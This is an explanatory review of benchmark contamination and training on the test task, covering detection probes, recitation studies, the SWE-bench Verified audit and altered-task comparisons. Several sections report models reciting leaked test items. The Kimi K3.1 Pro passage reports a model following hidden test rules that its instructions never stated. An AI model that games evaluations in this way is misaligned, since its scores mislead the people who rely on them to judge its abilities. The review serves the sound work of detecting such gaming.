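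The choice of benchmarks may also have favoured the method. Every benchmark needed at least 1,000 training examples, which excludes many recent ones. The researchers also dropped six because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. None of the 24 benchmarks covers programming or the use of software tools.

Zhang and colleagues say they measure a model's "potential" rather than its performance out of the box. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records should care about potential. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot a question should care how well it answers now, and benefits if the developer has already trained it thoroughly on similar tasks.

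### Adjusting scores or policing data

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both studies, argues that researchers should adjust for test practice instead of trying to prevent it. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he asks whether one would prefer a worse student who prepared more for the exam or a better student who prepared less. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust for preparation. He also argues that rankings are benchmarks' main contribution to science, because they often carry over to new datasets while exact scores do not. A benchmark therefore loses much of its scientific value if unequal practice distorts its rankings.

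Equal fine-tuning is also practical because it doesn't require knowing what each model has seen. Developers don't have to reveal their training data, methods for detecting that data work only partly, and the line between legitimate and illegitimate practice is unclear. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt published in October, introduces him as someone who thinks benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed.

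Other researchers consider leaked test data the more urgent problem. *Position* (2025) argues that a test should count as leaked as soon as anyone shares its data online or even sends it to a model over a network. It recommends replacing fixed test sets with repeatable procedures and holding time-limited competitions in which independent teams attempt a task in parallel. These measures would protect against memorized answers, but the results on GPQA and MuSR suggest that they would not make up for unequal training on the test task. The two proposals therefore address different problems, and an evaluator could use both.

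Adjustment might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game in which developers decide how much effort to put into training for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies developers choose, at least one could gain by changing its own. Under mild conditions, giving every model the same fine-tuning before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. Intuitively, developers gain little from training for the test themselves if every model will get the same training anyway. Real companies care about more than the ranking, which limits how far the result applies to them.

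Adjusting for training on the test task can take a lot of compute. For the original 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, while all the testing took 400. Many new benchmarks also have no training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning at test time to adapt each model to the task without separate training data. In its experiments, this brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA much closer together, as ordinary fine-tuning had done.

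The greatest obstacle is that some companies, including the makers of the strongest models, do not easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault. That may be fair, but evaluators still lack an adjusted ranking of the models that most people ask about.

### What this means for estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers use benchmark scores to estimate how quickly training methods improve. If this year's models achieve last year's scores with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. In the invented example at the start of this section, a lead of 7 points equalled the gain from about three times the compute. An analyst would count this as a threefold gain in efficiency, even though a little training on multiple-choice questions could give an old model the same 7 points.

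Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main way model families have come to score higher on benchmarks for the same compute. Better pretraining data can have the same effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a fast classifier to recognize the top tenth, and keeps only that share of the text. A model trained on this text will do better on those benchmarks without more compute. Whether this is algorithmic progress depends partly on the definition, but the method is likely to help less on tasks that weren't used to select the data.

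A prominent recent estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the formula

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. Each model gets one capability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

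Combining benchmarks protects against some kinds of test practice. If a developer trains a model for one benchmark, the model scores higher there than its capability value predicts, and the excess shows up as an error in the fit. Ho and colleagues saw something like this with Claude models, which did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. But if developers train models on a format that many benchmarks share, scores on all of those benchmarks rise together. The fit then assigns the models a higher capability, and readers can't tell from the scores that practice was the reason.

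Some of the measured gain in efficiency probably reflects test practice. The gains of 2024 base models shrank to a sixth, but that doesn't justify dividing Ho and colleagues' estimate by six, because format practice is largely a one-time gain. Once every model can handle multiple-choice questions, more practice adds little, so it would inflate the growth rate mainly for the years in which developers adopted it. The capability scale also predicts how long a task models can complete, measured by the time people need for it, with an R² of 0.85. Multiple-choice skill alone would hardly explain that, but practice on programming and agent tasks might, because it could improve both the benchmark scores and the ability to complete long tasks.

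Perplexity is a check that does not depend on question formats. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the scaling-laws paper, responded with Anthropic's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports.

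This need not contradict the finding that newer models had hardly improved at equal compute, because Kaplan is describing much larger models, two years later, and includes what they learn from reinforcement learning. Both companies' curves show prediction error falling over time, which practice with multiple-choice questions would not explain. But more compute also lowers the error, so the curves alone do not show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

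Perplexity also leaves out a lot, including what models learn from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open models that reason step by step and whose base versions predicted text equally well. Their combined benchmark scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the benchmark progress came from something other than better text prediction.

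That half includes any gains from training on the test task, but it also includes gains from reasoning skills that models learned through reinforcement learning and can use on other tasks, so it is not an estimate of the former. To separate the two, researchers would have to give older base models the same later training as newer ones, then compare the older and newer models on tasks that neither set of developers had trained for.

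The result of even such an experiment would depend on the size of the models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. All 56 models were trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOPs, about a hundredth of the level Kaplan mentions. A method that helps only in larger runs would not have affected their scores, with or without fine-tuning.

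## Can a model's own outputs reveal what it was trained on?

If evaluators suspect that a benchmark leaked into a model's training data, but can neither read that data nor fine-tune the model, they have to look for signs in the model's outputs. This problem is called membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Some methods need the probability that the model assigns to each token. Anyone can compute these probabilities for an open model, but many commercial services do not reveal them. Other methods need only the text the model writes.

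### Unusually low loss

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it has seen, so the simplest test is to measure its loss on benchmark items and check for unusually low values. But predictable text also has a low loss, even if the model wasn't trained on it. One way to adjust for this is the Zlib ratio, which compares the loss with how much a file-compression program shrinks the text, because predictable text shrinks more.

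Shi, Ajith and colleagues proposed another remedy, Min-K% probability, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). An unseen text usually contains a few surprises, such as a name or number that the model could not have guessed. A text from the training data should contain fewer. The method therefore ignores most of the text and averages over the least likely tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1 / |E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E,

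where E is the K% of tokens with the lowest probability and |E| is their number. A score closer to zero points to training data. The table compares two invented questions of ten tokens each, with K = 20.

| | Eight likeliest tokens | Two least likely tokens | Average over all tokens | Min-K% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.5 each | 0.2 each | −0.88 | −1.61 |
| Question B | 0.9 each | 0.02 each | −0.87 | −3.91 |

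The average log-probability across all tokens is nearly the same for the two texts. Min-K% rates A as more likely to be training text because the model gave none of its tokens a very low probability.

These methods have not performed well in tests. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 13 models with known training data. Each method had to separate datasets that a model had trained on from datasets published later. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 50%. Plain loss reached 75.7%, Min-K% 78.5% and the Zlib ratio 89.6%.

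Judging single items is even harder, especially when a model has seen most of its training texts only once. The scores also have no natural scale, so a tester needs comparison texts to decide which scores are suspicious. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes Min-K% and similar probes as "noisy and contested".

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) takes a different approach, based on the order of a benchmark's questions. A benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, the questions are exchangeable, meaning any other order would have been just as likely. A model that was not trained on the file should then not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, whereas a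 model that was trained on it may.

Suppose a benchmark has four questions, which can be arranged in 24 orders. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to the whole text in each order and ranks the results. If the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 24 places. If it comes first, the p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the chance of it ranking first without contamination. If it comes third, the p-value is 3/24, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence of contamination.

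Nobody can try every order of 1,000 questions, so in practice the tester draws random shuffles:

p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / (1 + all shuffles).

With 99 shuffles, none of which beats the published order, p = 1/100.

This test controls the rate of false alarms. A tester who flags a model only when p is below 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a clean one, however easy the questions are. This guarantee depends on exchangeability. If a benchmark's file groups questions by subject or sorts them by difficulty, even a clean model may assign a higher probability to the published order, so the tester should shuffle only within groups.

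The test can also easily miss a leak. If the questions entered the training data one by one from study websites, or if the developer shuffled them before training, the model was never trained on them in their published order. A high p-value therefore doesn't rule out training on the questions.

### Finishing the question

Golchin and Surdeanu, in *Time Travel in LLMs* (2024), gave a model the first part of a test question and checked whether it reproduced the rest. This method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works on commercial models that don't reveal them.

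A model can sometimes complete a test question correctly without having seen it in training, though. If a tester gives a model the words "A bus carries 28 passengers on each of 3 morning trips and half as many", the model might well continue with evening trips, because morning suggests evening. It would be less likely to guess that there are two evening trips, or the exact wording of the final question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* raises this objection to completion tests in general, because the tester has already supplied part of the answer.

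A related probe hides a passage in the middle of a test item and asks the model to fill it in. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that check chip designs, uses this probe on 60 of its tasks. Its developers hid two passages per task and gave each of four models one guess per passage, or 480 guesses in all. The models rarely recovered the exact text, which the developers took as evidence that the risk of contamination was low.

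They counted a guess as correct only if it matched the original exactly, including capitalization. A model that had trained on a reworded specification, or had seen the original once and kept only its meaning, would fail. The result is decent evidence that the models had not memorized the wording, but much weaker evidence about whether they had trained on similar tasks.

### Does an example help?

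Zawalski and colleagues based their method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), on an observation about few-shot prompting. Including one item from an unfamiliar dataset in the prompt usually helps a model predict the next item, because the model picks up the style and format. If the model has already learned the dataset, the extra item helps little and may disrupt memorized sequences.

GSM8K was not in Pythia's training data. When the tester put a GSM8K problem about ticket prices in front of one about pupils in a class, Pythia assigned a higher probability to most tokens of the second problem. Pythia was trained on papers from the research site arXiv, and putting one physics abstract in front of another lowered the probability it assigned to almost every token of the second abstract.

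For each item x, the tester computes

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone.

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that become harder to predict, meaning Δ is negative. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination and scores below 60% as no evidence of it. They also recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because highly varied datasets can score up to 60% even when no model has seen them.

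CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9% in the comparison with the older methods. This was an easier test than detecting a typical leak, because the training datasets were mostly large sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, and the models had seen a great many documents from them. A benchmark with a thousand questions that leaked once would produce a much weaker signal. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset raised that dataset's score above 90% in every case tested, but fine-tuning exposes a model to the data much more heavily than an accidental leak does.

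CoDeC appears to measure familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular passages. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, CoDeC scores on the model's training datasets rose steeply in the first 2% of training and then stayed roughly stable. After 2% of training, the model could have seen only a small part of those datasets, so it cannot have memorized most of the sampled texts.

An experiment with MMLU supports this. After fine-tuning on some MMLU questions, Pythia had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had never seen. Training on altered versions of the questions also raised the score on the originals. CoDeC is the only probe here that reacts strongly to training data other than copies, but this also means a high score does not prove that the benchmark itself leaked.

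CoDeC can also fail. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, because its training for chat and reasoning had made it bad at continuing plain text. It tended to end the passage and start a conversation instead. At the other extreme, a 253-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored below 20% on every benchmark. Zawalski and colleagues think larger models rely less on memorization, but if CoDeC reacts less to larger models, it might also miss more of what they were trained on.

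### Models that keep writing

The most direct evidence of leaked tests comes from a November 2026 study by researchers at the AI research group GAIR and their collaborators, who tested base models from four Chinese companies on 20 benchmarks. They gave each model an ordinary few-shot prompt and let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model usually generates new questions in the same format, but some of these models reproduced other questions from the test set, with the correct answers.

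Given an MMLU question on abstract algebra, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next three questions in the test file, in order. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 14 of the next 15 questions it produced matched the test set completely. It also reproduced a HumanEval problem, including the benchmark creators' misspelling of "example" as "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base repeated the typo.

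Unlike a completion test, this probe gives the model no part of the item it reproduces. The researchers counted a match only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, differing only in capitalization and spacing. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different program that worked did not count.

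| Share of test items recited, in per cent | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval+ | 6.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| WinoGrande | 14.4 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 |

The WinoGrande row is not evidence that the models were trained on the benchmark. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can often work out the other. All four models "recited" about the same share.

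Coincidence cannot plausibly explain the matches on the other benchmarks, but the matches do not show how the items got into the training data. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a web crawl can pick up a copy of the whole file, with its order and typos intact. The large differences between the four models suggest that developers have some control over whether benchmark items get in, through either their choice of sources or their filters.

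A result of zero is much less informative. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* notes in an appendix that finding no match "does not establish that the training data were contamination-free". A strict rule can miss a lot. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, yet ERNIE's share drops from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+, most likely because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions. Someone who tested only HumanEval+ would have concluded that ERNIE had seen very few of the problems.

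### Counting recited items as wrong

To find out how much a score depends on leaked items, the researchers define an Anti-Hack score. They mark every recited item as wrong and leave the total number of items unchanged:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers on items the model did not recite / all items.

This changed the ranking of the four models. ERNIE fell from the highest average, 85.2%, to the lowest, 68.6%. MiMo fell from 80.0% to 75.0%, while the models from DeepSeek and Tencent each lost less than 2 points.

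But ERNIE is not necessarily the weakest of the four models. If a model recites 80 of a test's 100 items and answers 78 of those correctly, along with 15 of the other 20, its ordinary score is 93% and its Anti-Hack score is 15%. Without the leak, it might have solved none of the 80 recited items or all of them, so its score could have been anywhere from 15% to 95%. The Anti-Hack score is the bottom of that range because it counts every recited item as wrong, even those the model could have solved by itself.

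The published figures for ERNIE also allow a less pessimistic calculation, which is its accuracy on the items it did not recite.

| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on items not recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE correctly solved about 92% of the problems it recited and about 86% of the others. If the others were new to it, the leak raised its score by only a few points, and ERNIE can do school mathematics quite well. But the probe may have missed some problems that ERNIE had seen. The unrecited problems may also differ in difficulty from the recited ones, so 86% is not a reliable estimate of ERNIE's ability.

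For the same reason, even the lower bound holds only if the leak did not help the model with the items it did not recite. In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, Qwen models trained on copies of half of MuSR also improved on the other half, and the Anti-Hack score would not remove such a gain.

### Traces in coding agents

Agents that work on software leave other kinds of traces of their training data. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 and used it to track progress, but stopped reporting scores in February 2026.

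One reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that required a function name the problem description never mentioned. A model is unlikely to pass such a test unless it has memorized the original fix.

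OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models from their outputs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then built an automated system to question models. GPT-5 received each problem with its official solution and had 15 turns to draw out another model's knowledge of it, changing its approach as it went. One judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much. People then reviewed the strongest cases.

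All three models tested reproduced details of some problems. Given a short piece of a problem description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the official solution added. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the main change and the line numbers from only the problem's ID number.

The audit established that each model had been trained on at least some of the solutions. OpenAI refers only to "certain tasks" and gives no overall rate, so the share of any model's score that came from memory is unknown. The examples also do not show that the benchmark file was in the training data, because the models could also have learned the repairs from the projects' public code. This makes little difference to the score, since a model that learned a repair from the project's history has still been trained on the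 answer.

On SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommends, the same procedure found fewer and weaker traces, and no model reproduced a complete solution. This comparison is useful because a procedure that could make any model look contaminated should have done so there too.

### Rules that nobody stated

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the extra training was largely reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

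Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker examined K3 and K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while K3 never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

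The GAIR team repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so in 1. When the team wrote the beginning of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks and K3 in 6.

A single output can be misleading evidence of what a model was trained on. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without specifying vocal ranges, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Music textbooks give typical ranges for these voices, so a model that had learned from them might list similar ones. A case from a laboratory task is harder to explain by general knowledge. K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction to its calculation and had a physical reason to apply it, but rejected it because of an instruction that the task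 did not contain. The result fell within the range the hidden test accepted.

The comparison with K3 is stronger evidence than any single case. Both models have the same base, so the difference probably arose in later training. Reinforcement learning could have produced it without showing the model any test code. If the training tasks included the benchmark's tasks or close copies, every attempt that happened to follow a hidden rule would have earned a reward, and the model would gradually have learned the rule. This explanation is a conjecture, since outsiders cannot see the training tasks. An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule, and K3's 6 cases in 66 suggest either that the judge was sometimes wrong or that K3 had some exposure too.

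### When the traces fade

A model may also keep the benefit of leaked benchmark questions after most signs of the leak have disappeared. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, then tried to distinguish those questions from the other half with ten detection methods.

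In the first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to reason from worked solutions. Training on clean questions raised its average accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding the benchmark questions raised it by another 8.8. At this point, several methods could detect the contamination, and the best reached an AUC of 89%.

The researchers then gave the model standard further training on clean questions. The AUC of the best method fell to 80%, and that of plain loss fell from 75% to 61%. The contaminated model kept most of its extra accuracy, still scoring 7.1 points above the clean model from the earlier stage and 5.0 points above a clean model given the same further training. Ordinary training can therefore weaken the traces of a leak even if the developer is not trying to hide it.

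In the second experiment, the researchers contaminated four existing reasoning models as the last step of training. Average accuracy rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but almost all the detection methods did little better than guessing. The best had an AUC of around 60%.

Most detection methods assume that a contaminated model will be more confident on the questions it has seen than on others. But these models' confidence rose by about the same amount on both halves of each benchmark. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a way of reasoning that suits the whole benchmark instead of memorizing particular solutions. The MuSR experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues produced the same pattern in accuracy. This matters for task-similar data because a method that compares seen with unseen questions cannot detect a gain that covers both.

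The experiments used models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some of the benchmarks have only 30 questions, so individual AUC values are rough. The detection methods had to use the models' own answers, because an outsider would not have the worked solutions used in training.

### Practice without copies

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 new word problems that are like the one about Nadia's tickets but are not in GSM8K. The model has never seen the order of the GSM8K file, so the permutation test finds nothing. If an evaluator lets the model keep writing, it will produce more problems about tickets and lunches, which match no test item. Its loss will probably fall on both GSM8K and other school problems, but a model that had become better at mathematics in some other way might show the same change.

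CoDeC might react to training this close, but it is less likely to flag training on more distant data. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on other question-and-answer benchmarks, its CoDeC score on MMLU rose only slightly and stayed far below the warning level. Yet Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the newer models' 7-point lead on MMLU by training on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Training that strongly affects the ranking can therefore go undetected by the most sensitive of these probes.

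Checking a model's outputs can miss even real test questions if someone reworded them before training, as with the GPQA questions in the training data of Soofi S. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not count paraphrases as matches, so a model that recited the reworded questions would still have scored zero.

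## What do fresh and altered tests show?

Even if a model's outputs show no trace of a leak, an evaluator can write a new test and compare the scores. If a model scores 90% on the old test and 78% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, part of its old score was specific to the old questions. This comparison requires no access to the training data or token probabilities, and it can reveal the effect of reworded copies of test questions, which most probes of a model's outputs miss.

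If the model scores 90% on both the old and new tests, memorized answers cannot explain its old score, because it has no memorized answers to the new questions. The old questions may still have leaked, but if so, the leak made little difference, perhaps because the model could have solved them anyway. The model may also have been trained on thousands of similar problems, which would help it equally on both tests. For example, the MuSR gains that Spiesberger and colleagues measured extended to mysteries with no duplicate in the training data, so scores would probably not have dropped on a fresh batch from the same program.

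Both conclusions depend on the new questions being as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to ensure.

### Datasets from before and after training

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the first GPT-3 to Vicuna, on existing datasets for 16 classification tasks and one task that requires a longer output. They compared each model's results on datasets released before its developers collected the training data with its results on datasets released afterwards. The training data for the first GPT-3 ended in October 2019, for example, so nine of the classification datasets were older and seven were newer.

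The researchers counted how often a model beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. On newer datasets where the researchers found no sign of exposure, the models rarely beat it by a significant margin, with or without solved examples in the prompt. Some of what looked like few-shot learning in these early models may therefore have come from seeing the task in training.

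Newer datasets might be harder. To check this, Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult for language models, including GSM8K, and looked at how well fine-tuned models did on the rest. Release date explained almost none of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.001). But fine-tuning can hide difficulty that a model would face with only a few examples in its prompt. Several of the newer datasets cover specialized material, such as legal wills and statements by the US central bank. A fine-tuned model can learn the labelling conventions of such a dataset from thousands of examples, whereas a prompted model has to infer them from a few.

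There were also few newer datasets, only three or four for the models with the most recent training data. A later release date does not guarantee that a model never saw a dataset in training. The later GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on the central bank dataset, although it came out after their training data ended. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publication, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those inputs for training.

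They say that comparison by date catches most contamination but also raises false alarms, so they looked for other evidence too. On Spider, a benchmark for translating questions into database queries, they counted how often each model's output exactly matched the benchmark's own query. Models with more exact matches also had higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers consider this strong evidence of contamination, since a model working only from the question should not produce the answer's exact wording. But short database queries often have one natural form, so a more capable model would produce more exact matches even without contamination.

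### A new version of GSM8K

Difficulty is easier to match when the new questions are written for that purpose. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) hired writers to compose about 1,200 new school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the problems to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also checked that people solved both sets at similar rates and could hardly tell the two apart.

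Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. With about 1,000 questions in each test, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of just under 2 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. Several model families showed drops at almost every size, which is also unlikely to be due to chance. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

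Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests some memorization. The relationship was only moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization is probably not the full explanation. A developer can also inflate a model's GSM8K score without the model memorizing anything, by training on close imitations of the test or by picking the training run that scores best on it.

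The small drops for strong models are compatible with the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that training on the test task could account for a 19-point lead of newer models on GSM8K, because practice on word problems also helps with the new ones in GSM1k. The new test shows that the skill extends to unseen problems of this kind, but it can't show how the models acquired it or whether it extends to other mathematics.

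### Changing names and numbers

Writing 1,200 problems by hand is slow, and the set is fresh only until it leaks. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. In the bus problem from the first section, the number of passengers could change from 28 to 34, which changes the answer from 112 to 136. It could not change to 31, because half of 31 is not a whole number, so each template also needs rules about which values are allowed.

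The researchers used 50 versions of the test to see how much a score varies when only such details change. Many models scored lower on average across these versions than on the original questions. Gemma 2 9B fell from about 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Scores also varied by several points from one version to another, so a single result from 100 questions is not very reliable.

A drop in score here is consistent with memorization, but templates that allow awkward numbers can also make the test harder, since 34 × 3 may be harder for a model than 20 × 3. A stable score does little to rule out learning from leaked data, because every new version is a semantic duplicate of the original problem. A model that has learned the method for the bus problem from leaked data can apply it to any number of passengers.

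In another version, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, such as a remark that five of the bus passengers were carrying umbrellas. This lowered scores by up to 65%. The drop shows that irrelevant details easily mislead the models, which is a real weakness. But it is poor evidence of contamination, because such a clause could also mislead a model that had never seen GSM8K.

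### Correcting for difficulty

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) proposed a statistical method for comparing tests of unequal difficulty. It uses other models' scores to work out what a score on one test should correspond to on another.

Suppose a model scores 60% on a new reference test, and this puts it ahead of 70% of a group of reference models. The method then looks up the score on the original benchmark that would also put it ahead of 70% of them. If that score is 37%, the original benchmark is much harder, and a model with no special advantage should score about 37% on it. If the model actually scores 72%, the remaining 35 points need another explanation. In symbols, the estimated contamination is

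δ = S − H(S_ref),

where S is the model's score on the original benchmark, S_ref is its score on the reference test, and H converts a reference score into the expected original score. The researchers fit H as a smooth curve through the scores of 20 reference models and a model that guesses at random. To find out how uncertain δ is, they repeat the calculation many times with randomly drawn sets of models and questions.

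The meaning of a large δ depends on the reference test.

| Reference test | Example for the bus problem | What a large δ suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | The same trips and numbers in other words | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New items of the same kind | Nadia's tickets and lunch | The gain is limited to particular items |
| Another benchmark for the same task | A multiple-choice word problem from MathQA | The gain is limited to one benchmark |

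The third comparison can detect shallow generalization, which the first two would miss. Dekoninck and colleagues consider shallow generalization the least severe kind of contamination and advise interpreting it cautiously, because two benchmarks for the same skill can differ in other ways. They define contamination by its effect on the score rather than by what the training data contained, so a developer cannot escape detection just by rewording the leaked questions.

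To test ConStat, the researchers fine-tuned two small models in many ways on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. The method detected 89% of the models that depended on exact wording and 98% of those whose gain was limited to particular items. The best older methods detected 85% and 71%, even with the unrealistic advantage of clean questions for setting their thresholds. The researchers also found high levels of contamination in several public models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B and Yi 34B.

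The correction is less accurate if some of the reference models are also contaminated. The curve then includes part of the inflation, and ConStat underestimates δ. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that this at least makes false accusations less likely. But if every developer trains on similar data, as is now common, all scores could be inflated by the same amount, and ConStat would not detect it because it only tests whether a model has an unfair lead over others.

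### Altered coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, makes small changes to tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents with 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's developers wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which limits the risk that a model learned them from public code. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that such changes sharply reduced the scores of many agents.

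The GAIR researchers repeated the comparison with two models, using the same software for both versions. They gave each model four attempts at each original task and two at each altered task.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Although the sample is small, chance is unlikely to explain both drops. A cautious calculation, which treats the two versions as unrelated sets of 89 tasks with one result each, gives the drops standard errors of 6 to 7 points. Either true drop could still be half as large as the measured one, and the 2.5-point difference between the two models is too small to interpret at this precision.

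A greater concern is that the altered tasks may be harder. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks by a model before reinforcement learning. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature, and a common fault was to build most of the feature but forget one requirement. If agents often fail by forgetting one requirement, adding another requirement will turn some successes into failures, even for a model that has never seen the task.

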